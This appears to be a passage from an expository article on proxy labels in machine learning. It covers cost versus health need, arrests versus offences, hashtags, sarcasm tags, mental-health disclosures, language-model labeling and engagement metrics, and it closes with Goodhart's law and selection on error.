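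Later work gives more evidence of how widely such tools are used than of whether they have improved. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organization that pays for care reported using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", from care management to marketing. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that the field had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed models were biased. Proposed methods include AEquity, which Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues introduced in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) as a measure for finding bias in health datasets.

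In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) list the use of cost in place of need as a recurrent failure. They want ethics committees and journal editors to make investigators justify the target as well as the model's performance. They also argue that showing a variable measures its construct well is not enough, because the construct itself may be the wrong one to use. For example, an insurer could measure future spending perfectly and still have the wrong basis for deciding who gets a nurse.

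### Arrests in place of offences

According to figures that Liu and colleagues cite, over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools to inform decisions about defendants. Developers usually train these tools on rearrests. Researchers have long distrusted arrests for drug and traffic offences, because police find many of these offences by looking for them, and they look harder in some neighborhoods. Researchers trusted arrests for violence more, because police have less discretion over whether to make them, and the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches the racial mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys.

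In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested how well arrests stand in for offenses, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
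|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for each of the five crimes. This is the opposite of what people usually expect, and of what the evidence on drug offences shows. A developer who knows only that arrests are biased therefore doesn't know which way to correct the data.

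Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's figure for Black offenders far more than its figure for white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

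These differences would carry over into a risk tool. Suppose people released from jail in each city go on to commit 400 simple assaults that the police hear about. At the rates above, the records would show about 104 arrests in Memphis and 216 in Nashville. A tool trained on those records would associate low risk with any feature that distinguishes Memphis defendants from Nashville defendants. If the tool's features couldn't distinguish them, its scores would overpredict rearrest in Memphis and underpredict it in Nashville, and adjusting the scores to match each city's arrests would make them less accurate as measures of offending.

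The chance of arrest also varies by type of crime. Only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, compared with more than half of the aggravated assaults. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on any violent rearrest could therefore underestimate the risk from sex offenders and encourage judges to be too lenient with them. Most tools also use arrests as features, as part of a defendant's criminal history. That history undercounts past offences, particularly for frequent offenders, who are less likely to be caught for each crime.

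It is unclear why police forces in areas with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, especially the less serious ones, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Forces also differ in how they record crimes. If some leave out incidents that end without an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high, and part of the variation between places will come from differences in recording.

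The researchers tried to isolate the effect of race on arrest with a regression that adjusted for the victim, the weapon, the location and other details. The estimated effects for assault were close to zero, but they changed size and sometimes direction when the researchers gave more weight to certain kinds of incident. For example, white offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. A single correction factor for race would therefore be wrong for many of the people it was applied to.

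The FBI data don't allow a better correction. They contain only crimes known to the police, and they don't identify offenders, so nobody can follow one person from release to a new offence. They also include wrongful arrests and mostly record Hispanic people as white. Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining the FBI data with surveys in which people report their own offending, but many of those surveys cover only young people in a few places.

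### Diseases that nobody tested for

A hospital record has a similar gap when a doctor doesn't order a test. Developers often label untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that doctors test some groups less than others at the same level of risk, so this practice gives the undertested groups more false negatives. They call the difference in testing rates disparate censorship.

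Suppose doctors test a random 80% of patients in group A and a random 40% in group B, and the test is always right. A patient in A with a 20% chance of disease has a 16% chance of a positive label. A patient in B with a 30% chance of disease has only a 12% chance of a positive label. If the features reveal which group a patient belongs to, even indirectly through an address or type of insurance, a well-trained model will rank the second patient below the first. It will still rank patients correctly within each group, so checking the groups separately would not reveal the mistake.

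The abandoned celiac project included only patients with a test result, so its sample was unrepresentative. Counting untested patients as healthy includes everyone, but the label then partly reflects doctors' decisions about whom to test. Testing some patients at random, whether or not a doctor would have ordered the test, would avoid both problems but require many unnecessary tests.

Undertesting could also affect the better label in the care-management study, because a count of chronic conditions includes only those that were diagnosed. Black patients in that sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, but almost twice as many emergency visits. It is hard to say whether doctors missed more of Black patients' conditions. If they did, the true gap in health at a given score was larger than 26.3%.

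### Treatment that hides a risk

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead a model if treatment changed the outcome. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, recounts a well-known case from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained a neural network on records from Pittsburgh-area hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The network learned that patients with asthma had a low risk. They did die less often, because hospitals knew they were vulnerable and treated them aggressively. Doctors wanted the predictions to help them allocate hospital beds, and a model that followed this pattern would have given asthma patients low priority if the researchers had not noticed the problem in time.

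Suppose that with ordinary care, 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of other patients. Intensive care reduces the risk for asthma patients to 5%, and the hospital gives it to all of them. Its records then show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. Every label is correct, but the model that fits them best will predict a lower risk for asthma patients. Using those predictions to decide who needs intensive care would withhold it from the patients whose death rate it had lowered.

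Tal argues that doctors and developers had different targets without realizing it. The doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same care, but the records showed who died under the care each patient actually received. Better data would not have helped, because the lower death rate among asthma patients was real. A more transparent model might have made the asthma rule easier to spot, but it would have learned the same rule.

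His proposed remedy borrows from the science of measurement, where people use physics to work out how a clock or thermometer would behave without outside influences, and judge it by that. In medicine, this would mean using knowledge of how treatment works to estimate what would have happened under equal care. This is feasible if similar patients received different treatments. In the invented hospital, every asthma patient had intensive care, so the records contain no examples of them under ordinary care, and any estimate would have to rely on other evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a mild form of the problem, since a successful care program would have made high-scoring patients healthier, which would make their scores look wrong. They ran several checks and found no sign of an effect large enough to matter.

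### When an extra feature helps with arrests and hurts with crime

Developers who must use a poor label can still choose the features. As the first section described, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that adding a person's neighborhood can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of offending. Suppose that police make an arrest for one in ten offences in a lightly policed neighborhood and one in four in a heavily policed neighborhood. Ann lives in the first and Bea in the second, and each had two arrests last year. At those rates, two arrests correspond to about 20 offences for Ann and 8 for Bea.

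People change, so a sensible forecast for next year moves both figures towards the average. If the average is 10 and the forecast moves them halfway, it is 15 offences for Ann and 9 for Bea. At the same arrest rates, that means 1.5 expected arrests for Ann and 2.25 for Bea. A model given their neighborhoods will correctly assign Bea the higher risk of arrest, but a judge who reads this as her risk of offending will wrongly conclude that she is more likely to offend than Ann. A model given only their past arrests will assign them the same score, which is a smaller error if the score is read as risk of offending.

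The paper's theorem gives an exact account of the trade-off. Let *G* be the amount by which the extra feature reduces the average squared error on the proxy. Let *C* be the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome, among people who are alike on the other features. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. For models that predict the average proxy value as well as the features allow, adding the feature changes the squared error on the true outcome by

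*G* − 2*C*.

The feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse whenever *C* is less than half of *G*. This includes any negative *C*, as in the first section's case of opposite correlations, but also small positive values.

The researchers illustrated this with a simulated population in which past behavior affects future behavior, and both behavior and neighborhood affect arrests. In a version where each of those links has a strength of 0.4, neighborhood has no effect on behavior, and every variable has a variance of 1, adding neighborhood to past arrests reduces the squared error on future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, so *G* is about 0.115. *C* is about −0.024. The error on future behavior therefore rises by 0.16, from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than the error of 1 from guessing the average for everyone.

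For a more realistic test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The county had data on rearrests but not on who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They assumed that the chance of a new offence depended on age, past arrests and whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district, and they varied the strength of the district's effect. Leaving the district out gave a better AUC for offending if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Someone who believes that crime really is concentrated in those districts could therefore accept the theorem and still include the feature.

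More policing doesn't always make an offence more likely to lead to an arrest. In FBI data, Fogliato and colleagues found that police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders tended to have more officers per resident but lower arrest rates for simple assault. In a place like Memphis, where an assault is less likely to lead to an arrest, someone with two arrests has probably committed more assaults than someone in Nashville with the same record, and is less likely to be arrested for the next one. The city's correlations with assaults and with future arrest have both flipped, so their signs are still opposite, and leaving out the city would still help if the city had little effect on behavior.

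A second test used the care-management data, which include both costs and later health. To protect patients, the public version contains synthetic records that imitate the real ones. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every program size, and selected more Black patients.

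Removing 22 predictors made the model fairer and more accurate about need, even though it was still trained to predict cost. The result is useful for teams that have only a poor label, but this team could confirm it only because the data also contained a better one, chronic conditions. Anyone with the same data could train on that label directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

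Sometimes people's own reports are a better label than the records about them. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation is that stress or other conditions outside the knee make their pain worse. Another is that the standard grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some of the damage.

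A model trained on radiologists' grades can't settle this, because it would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss. In a 2021 study, Pierson, Cutler, Leskovec, Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported. Every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find, according to slides about the work from the National Academies. The team got them from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a government-funded study that had collected both. They trained the network on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 other patients.

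Pain reports depend on many things that an X-ray can't show. To the extent that those things are unrelated to the image, they act like random label error, and the network learns only the part of pain that is visible in the knee. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's prediction also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did.

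The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. When the team retrained the network without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the radiologists' grade.

The main doubt is whether the network found damage in the knee. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models used X-rays from the same initiative to predict, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee X-ray doesn't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the models must have used other clues. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identify one likely clue, the clinic that took the X-ray, since patients and their outcomes differed between clinics. A network could use such clues to infer a patient's race or income, and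 from that predict the patient's pain.

The knee team had checked for this. Their network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade even among patients of the same race or social background, and they found no sign that it depended on one clinic or on marks in the image. Those checks make it unlikely that the whole result is an artifact, but the team couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used, so some of the 43% may have come from a shortcut. The predictions were also weak for individuals, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

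The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients whose X-rays look worse are more likely to have surgery. The team simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with both severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's measure of damage, while counting the same number of knees as severe, doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that these extra patients would benefit from surgery as much as those who qualify now, and a trial would have to show this before hospitals changed their rules.

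## Using people's own tags and posts as labels

People on social media describe their moods, opinions and photos unprompted, unlike the patients in the knee study, who rated their pain because researchers asked them to. Many add a hashtag, an emoticon or a stock phrase that sums up what they mean. Developers can use these as training labels without paying anyone to annotate the posts, a method known as distant supervision.

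*On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* (Ebrahimi, Yazdavar and Sheth, 2017) describes emoticons as one source of labels for training a model to tell happy tweets from unhappy ones. For example, a developer could collect a large number of tweets that contain either ":)" or ":(", delete the emoticon from each, and train the model on the remaining text, using ":)" as the label for happy and ":(" as the label for unhappy. If the emoticons stayed in, the model could look for them and ignore the words. If the training works, the model can also classify tweets that never had an emoticon.

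Some markers have no opposite. For example, there is no matching tag for sincere tweets, so a developer who collects tweets tagged #sarcasm usually takes random tweets without that tag as negative examples.

The method assumes that a marker means roughly the same thing whoever uses it, but people tag for different reasons. Many want others to find their post, which encourages accurate tags such as #cat. Others use a tag to join a campaign or a community, so it may indicate more about the writer than about the post. Some people use tags as jokes, which can reverse their usual meaning. And because tagging is optional, a missing #cat tag is only weak evidence that a photo doesn't show a cat.

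### Billions of tagged photos

Tags have had their clearest success in image recognition. In the 2010s, developers usually gave an image model its first training, called pretraining, on ImageNet, a collection of photos that people had sorted into categories. The standard version has 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 categories. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) instead pretrained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos.

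The Facebook team first turned hashtags into categories. It used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to choose noun tags and merge those that meant the same thing, so #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label. This gave about 17,000 labels. A smaller set of about 1,500 covered only ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

In one set of a billion Instagram photos, each photo had about two usable tags. The researchers trained the network to give each tag on a photo with *k* tags a probability of 1/*k*, so a photo tagged #dog and #beach should get 50% for each. Training the network to predict yes or no separately for every tag worked much worse. The researchers suggest that this method might need a way to fill in tags that users had left out. A few tags were far more popular than the rest, and showing the network rarer tags more often than they occur on Instagram improved accuracy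 by 5 to 6 percentage points.

After pretraining, the team replaced the part of the network that predicted hashtags with a new part for ImageNet's categories, then trained the whole network further on ImageNet's own labels, a step called fine-tuning. The best network's first guess was right for 85.4% of ImageNet's test photos, compared with 79.8% for a network trained on ImageNet alone.

That record came from 940 million of the 3.5 billion photos, those with the 1,500 matching labels. The choice of labels mattered even at this scale. Networks pretrained on the matching labels did better on ImageNet's 1,000 categories than networks pretrained on twice as many photos with the broader set. But on a harder test with 9,000 categories, the networks pretrained on the broader set did better by about 7 points.

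To test how much wrong tags hurt, the researchers replaced a random share of the tags on a billion photos with other tags, drawn according to how common each was. With 10% replaced, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 point, and with 25% replaced it fell by about 2 points. They trained only a simple final layer on ImageNet for this test, because full fine-tuning might have hidden the damage. The added mistakes were random and unrelated to what was in the photo, and large datasets handle that kind of label error best. Instagram users' own mistakes probably follow patterns, and the experiment didn't test their effect.

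The networks also predicted concrete words better than abstract ones, with a correlation of 0.43 between a word's concreteness and how well they predicted its tag. Photos tagged #eiffeltower look much alike, while photos tagged #party vary widely. A tag names what is in a photo but doesn't show where it is. On a task of locating points on people's bodies, pretraining on Instagram gave slightly worse results than pretraining on ImageNet (65.3% compared with 67.0%).

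Four years later, *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 3.6 billion photos, about 27,000 labels and newer kinds of network. The best model reached 88.6% on ImageNet. The same type of network had already reached 88.6% after pretraining on JFT-300M, a private dataset of 300 million images whose labels seem to have had more human curation. Matching that result with hashtags therefore took about twelve times as many photos, although the training methods differed and little is known about how JFT was labeled. Using more photos may still be worthwhile when the labels are free.

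Singh and colleagues compare hashtags with two other cheap options. Self-supervised learning needs no labels because the network learns from the images themselves, while models such as CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images with their captions. Both approaches have since become more common than hashtags for pretraining image models. Captions are still organic labels and have many of the same faults as tags, but they can describe much more of the picture.

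### Why wrong tags did so little harm

The finished ImageNet model no longer had its hashtag layer, and it had learned the ImageNet categories from more than a million ImageNet labels. Hashtags could only affect the result through the visual features the network had learned to detect, such as fur, wheels or the shape of a beak. A network can learn to detect fur from photos tagged #cat even if some of them show no cat and many cat photos have no tag.

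The test was also independent of the tags. If pretraining on Instagram had taught the network something useless, the team would have seen a low ImageNet score. ImageNet's labels have errors too, but there is no reason to expect them to match the errors Instagram users make.

Distant supervision for opinions, sarcasm or illness usually lacks both safeguards. The tag serves as both the first and the final label, and developers often test the model on more posts with the same tag, so a model that has learned the wrong thing can still get an excellent score.

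### A slogan that opponents also used

Ebrahimi and colleagues tracked opinion on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election, starting with 10,000 hand-labeled tweets about five candidates. But the topics changed with every scandal and debate, and a model trained during the primaries performed poorly once the party conventions began. The team had to add newly labeled tweets every few days, which was slow and expensive.

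The slogans in supporters' tweets were a free source of fresh labels, but they could be unreliable. When the team examined tweets tagged #Imwithher, one of the best-known slogans for Hillary Clinton, only 43% were positive about her, and 27% used the tag sarcastically. The article doesn't give the sample size or explain the team's method, so these figures are rough. If they are close, a developer who labeled every #Imwithher tweet as pro-Clinton would have mislabeled more than half of them.

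The sarcasm was also more than four times as common in tweets with Clinton's slogan as in tweets about her in general, where the team found it in only about 6%. This uneven spread makes it a case of label bias. People who mocked the slogan presumably wrote about the things Clinton's opponents cared about. Once the developer deletes the tag, the model is trained on those complaints with the label "supports Clinton" and learns to treat them as signs of support. Adding the hashtags as features also made the team's classifier less accurate.

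A slogan is also a poor label for an election because it covers only one candidate. About 48% of the tweets named both Clinton and Donald Trump, and some were unenthusiastic about both. One person wanted Trump to lose but didn't really want Clinton to win. The team therefore trained a separate model for each candidate.

### Sarcasm that nobody tagged

Researchers have used tags more directly to detect sarcasm. They collect Twitter posts with #sarcasm and Reddit comments that end in "/s", which marks a comment as sarcastic. The label comes from the author, who should know whether the post is sarcastic. But Oprea and Magdy (2019) point out in *iSarcasm* that a tag can also be the topic, as when someone complains about #sarcasm, and that plenty of sarcastic posts have no tag.

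For an older dataset, researchers collected tweets with and without sarcasm tags, removed the tags and asked annotators whether each tweet was sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of these tweets, and found that the annotators had judged 58% of the originally tagged ones not to be sarcastic. The tags may have been misleading, or the annotators may have missed sarcasm that was obvious only with the tag.

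To get closer to what writers meant, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones that they had posted. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely. After a linguist removed the unconvincing cases, the collection contained 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. None of the sarcastic tweets had #sarcasm or the similar tags earlier researchers had searched for. Searching for those tags would have missed all 777, and a dataset built that way might have labeled some of them as sincere.

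The study reports F-scores. An F-score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. One type of network scored 0.874 on tweets labeled by tag but 0.364 on tweets labeled by their authors, which was the best score of the seven models compared on the author-labeled tweets. Another model scored 0.788 on Reddit comments labeled with "/s" but 0.286 on the author-labeled tweets. Sarcasm was about equally rare in those two datasets, roughly one post in five or six, so its rarity can't explain the second model's lower score on the tweets. The author-labeled collection is small, with only 87 sarcastic tweets in its test set, so the exact scores are uncertain.

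People found the task hard too. Oprea and Magdy had three annotators judge each tweet in the test set and took the majority view. The annotators missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, and 50 of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic were sincere according to their authors. Their precision was 0.55, their recall 0.70 and their F-score 0.62. Some of what authors mean isn't in the text, so a model can't find it there, whichever labels it is trained on.

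Still, tagged sarcasm is probably atypical, because writers have most reason to add #sarcasm when readers might otherwise take the tweet literally. The author-labeled tweets aren't a random sample either, because each contributor chose one to show to researchers, and nearly all of the contributors were in Britain or the United States.

Which label is right also depends on the use. A company that wants customers' opinions needs to know what the author meant. But for detecting hate speech, how readers take a post also matters, so annotators may be a better source than authors.

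### "I was diagnosed with"

Trusted labels are especially scarce in mental health because a diagnosis requires a clinician's time and the patient's consent, so researchers have turned to social media. One review, *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, found 75 studies and reported that predictions from social media often reach 80–90% accuracy without an in-person clinical assessment. It also found no standard way to judge whether the results were valid.

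Many of these studies use a phrase as the marker. In *SMHD*, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) searched Reddit for people who wrote that they had been diagnosed with one of nine conditions, including depression, autism and schizophrenia. Their software looked for a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with" within 40 characters of a condition's name, a synonym or a common misspelling. It left out anyone who also denied having a diagnosis.

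A person who mentions a diagnosis once probably discusses it elsewhere, so deleting the marker took more work than deleting an emoticon. Cohan and colleagues removed every post that used mental health terms or appeared in a mental health forum, and kept only people with at least 50 other posts. For comparison, they chose people who were active in the same forums but had never used those terms. The main dataset has 20,406 people with a reported diagnosis and 335,952 without one.

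The researchers checked 900 of the software's matches by hand and found that 95.8% of these posts did report a diagnosis of the condition in question. Nobody checked whether the writers had the condition.

Looser searches find far more people, but many are false matches. For *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 83,140 Reddit users who had written a post in 2024 containing both a diagnosis phrase and a mental health term. They ended with 739. Much of the drop came from also requiring a long enough posting history and a single condition. But the wording rules removed many posts too. Of 12,724 posts that contained both a first-person diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition, only 4,679 passed stricter rules that excluded uncertainty, denial and quotations from other people. Ma and colleagues treat even those posts as evidence of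 what a person said, not of a verified diagnosis.

### Testing the models on patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models trained on such labels could recognize patients. The researchers built three models to detect schizophrenia from Twitter data, each with a different proxy label from earlier research. For the first, they labeled everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organization as having the illness. For the second, they gave that label to people who had tweeted about their own diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read the tweets around each such disclosure and kept only the people whose disclosures seemed genuine. Each model learned to tell its group from ordinary Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers.

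The team also collected Facebook or Twitter archives from 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy volunteers. It trained a fourth model on data from 80% of the participants and tested all four models on the remaining 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

| Who counted as having schizophrenia in training | People with that label | AUC on others from the same source | AUC on the 29 clinic participants |
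|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organization | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who tweeted about their diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Those whose disclosures psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients with a clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best on data like its training data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was far below the 0.5 of random guessing, which means it usually ranked healthy people above patients. It flagged five of the nine healthy people and two of the twenty patients.

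The words it relied on help to explain this. People who follow a support organization include doctors, relatives and campaigners, and the model had learned to associate these followers with the words "mental health", "stigma" and "help". The patients rarely wrote about these subjects, and some swore a lot, which the model associated with good health. It flagged one healthy volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill. The model based on the psychiatrists' selection missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies, because it associated schizophrenia with people writing about their struggles.

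The psychiatrists agreed closely on which disclosures were genuine (kappa = 0.81), but they could judge only what people had chosen to post. *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, which introduced this way of labeling, acknowledges that nobody can confirm the diagnosis from Twitter without the person's psychiatric history.

The test included 29 people, so the table's scores of 0.38 and 0.51 are both compatible with guessing. The bigger problem is that the proxy models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth model was not affected by this change, so part of its advantage may have come from the website rather than the labels.

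Ernala and colleagues checked for this by comparing the language people used on the two sites, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, which they considered close enough to combine the data. But they treated a score of 0.907 between the followers' tweets and the patients' posts, on a similar measure, as an important difference, so the check is less reassuring than they suggest. Still, a switch of website can't easily explain why the three Twitter models performed so differently from one another. Their order also makes sense, since the labels that came closest to a diagnosis did best.

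*Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a systematic review, found that most studies had no clinical data and relied on psychiatrists' readings of people's profiles. The two studies with clinical diagnoses reported the most modest results.

### A language model in place of a tag

Researchers can now use a language model to label each post instead of relying on the user's tag. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, searched for keywords to collect posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They used Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, to label the posts in one dataset for whether the writer was expressing suicidal thoughts, and in the other for whether the writer was disclosing any mental health problem of their own. Two people also labeled a sample from each dataset and settled their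 disagreements, so that the team could compare the model's labels with theirs.

| | Suicidal thoughts | Any mental health problem |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the human check | 276 | 250 |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.762 | 0.595 |
| Kappa between model and people | 0.636 | 0.222 |
| Precision of the model's labels | 0.947 | 0.276 |
| Recall of the model's labels | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| F-score of the model's labels | 0.699 | 0.431 |
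| Best F-score of a classifier trained and tested on those labels | 0.916 | 0.905 |

When the language model labelled a post as expressing suicidal thoughts, it was nearly always right, but it missed 29 of 65 cases, often because the writer was indirect. It made the opposite mistake with mental health problems in general, finding 42 of 43 disclosures but wrongly labelling 110 other posts as disclosures. Many of these were awareness campaigns, comments about other people or everyday uses of words like "depressing". At that precision, only about 1,300 of the 4,793 posts it marked as disclosures in the whole dataset would be real ones.

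The classifiers' scores did not show that one set of labels was much worse than the other. The team trained smaller models on the labels and tested them on held-out posts labeled from the same source. The best scores for the two tasks were almost identical, at 0.916 and 0.905.

A better language model might well have done better, but the study didn't compare any. The two people had backgrounds in computing and weren't clinicians, and they agreed only moderately about what counted as disclosing a mental health problem. But the gap between 0.595 and 0.222 is too large for a vague definition alone to explain, and more than half of the language model's mistakes would have been easy to find by reading a few dozen posts.

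### People who never post about it

All of these labels come from people who chose to say something. People with schizophrenia may keep quiet because they expect a hostile response, according to *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, and some don't believe they are ill. In the patient study, most people with a clinical diagnosis had private accounts, but the researchers had found the Twitter users through public accounts. The patients were also all in treatment, which may not have been true of the Twitter users.

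Distant supervision usually puts people who never mention their condition in the comparison group. Cohan and colleagues excluded anyone who had used a mental health term from that group. This kept out people who discussed depression without reporting a diagnosis, but the group could still include people who had depression and never mentioned it.

Labeling users by whether they disclose depression puts some people with depression in the comparison group, but nearly all the negative labels are still correct. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 users have depression and 50 of them say so. The 50 become the positive examples, and the developer draws the comparison group from the other 9,950, of whom 450, or 4.5%, have depression. The larger problem is that the model learns how those 50 people write. If it can recognize 80% of people who disclose but only 20% of those who don't, it will find 40 of the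 first group and 90 of the second, or 26% of everyone with depression. Recall measured on held-out users who disclosed would be 80%.

Measuring opinion from tweets has the same weakness, since a few people write a large share of the tweets and many voters write none. Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend reporting opinion per user as well as per tweet. The per-user figure counts each person once, but it still leaves out people who never tweet.

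Ernala and colleagues suggest using public disclosures more modestly, to find people and invite them to join clinical studies. Those who accept could share their posts along with a proper diagnosis. This would still miss people who keep their illness to themselves, but the researchers would know which participants were ill.

Other users' reactions are unlikely to reveal who is struggling either. Ma and colleagues compared the language in people's posts, including signs of distress, with the votes and comments the posts received. Only 9 of 360 correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Their word lists missed many expressions of distress that human readers noticed, which would have weakened the measured correlations, so the study could have missed a modest link.

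## Using clicks, ratings and approval as labels

Hashtags come only from people who write posts, but websites can get many more labels from people who read, watch and rate posts. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including whether a user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). To train such a model, developers label tweets that people have already seen, for instance with a 1 if the person replied and a 0 if not. The site then puts the tweets with the highest predicted scores at the top.

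Chatbot companies can also use a thumbs-up, or a person's choice between two answers, as a label. The reaction is a proxy for something like "this was good for the user". The two often go together, but people also reply to tweets that make them angry and approve of wrong answers that they can't check.

A ranking model affects its own future labels, unlike a model trained on a fixed collection of photos, because people can react only to what the site shows them. If the model scores a good video too low, few people will see it, so there will be few reactions to correct the mistake. Writers learn which posts spread and write more like them. Users follow accounts that the ranking showed them, which changes what they see even after they switch the ranking off. The site also selects the items with the highest scores, and an item can score highly because it is good or because the label overstates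 its quality.

### Goodhart's law and selection on error

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the general problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) traces the better-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", to a 1997 essay by Marilyn Strathern about auditing in universities.

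Selection alone can weaken the link between a measure and a goal, even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose the true value of 1,000 videos to a viewer averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A model's score for each video equals its true value plus an unrelated error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20. True value and error both follow a bell curve. The ten videos with the highest scores will have an average score of about 110 but an average true value of only about 62, because error accounts for about 48 of the 60 points by which their scores exceed the average. The ten videos with the highest true value would average about 77.

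The split follows a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If *V* is the variance of the true value and *E* is the variance of the error, the share of a high score's lead that reflects true value is, on average,

*V* / (*V* + *E*).

Here that is 100 / (100 + 400), or one fifth. The correlation between score and value is 0.45 across all the videos but only about 0.15 among the top 1%, so the score helps little in choosing among those top videos. Even so, they are better than average, and choosing higher scores still gives better videos. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this kind of case benign, because the correlation can fall to zero while the goal keeps improving.

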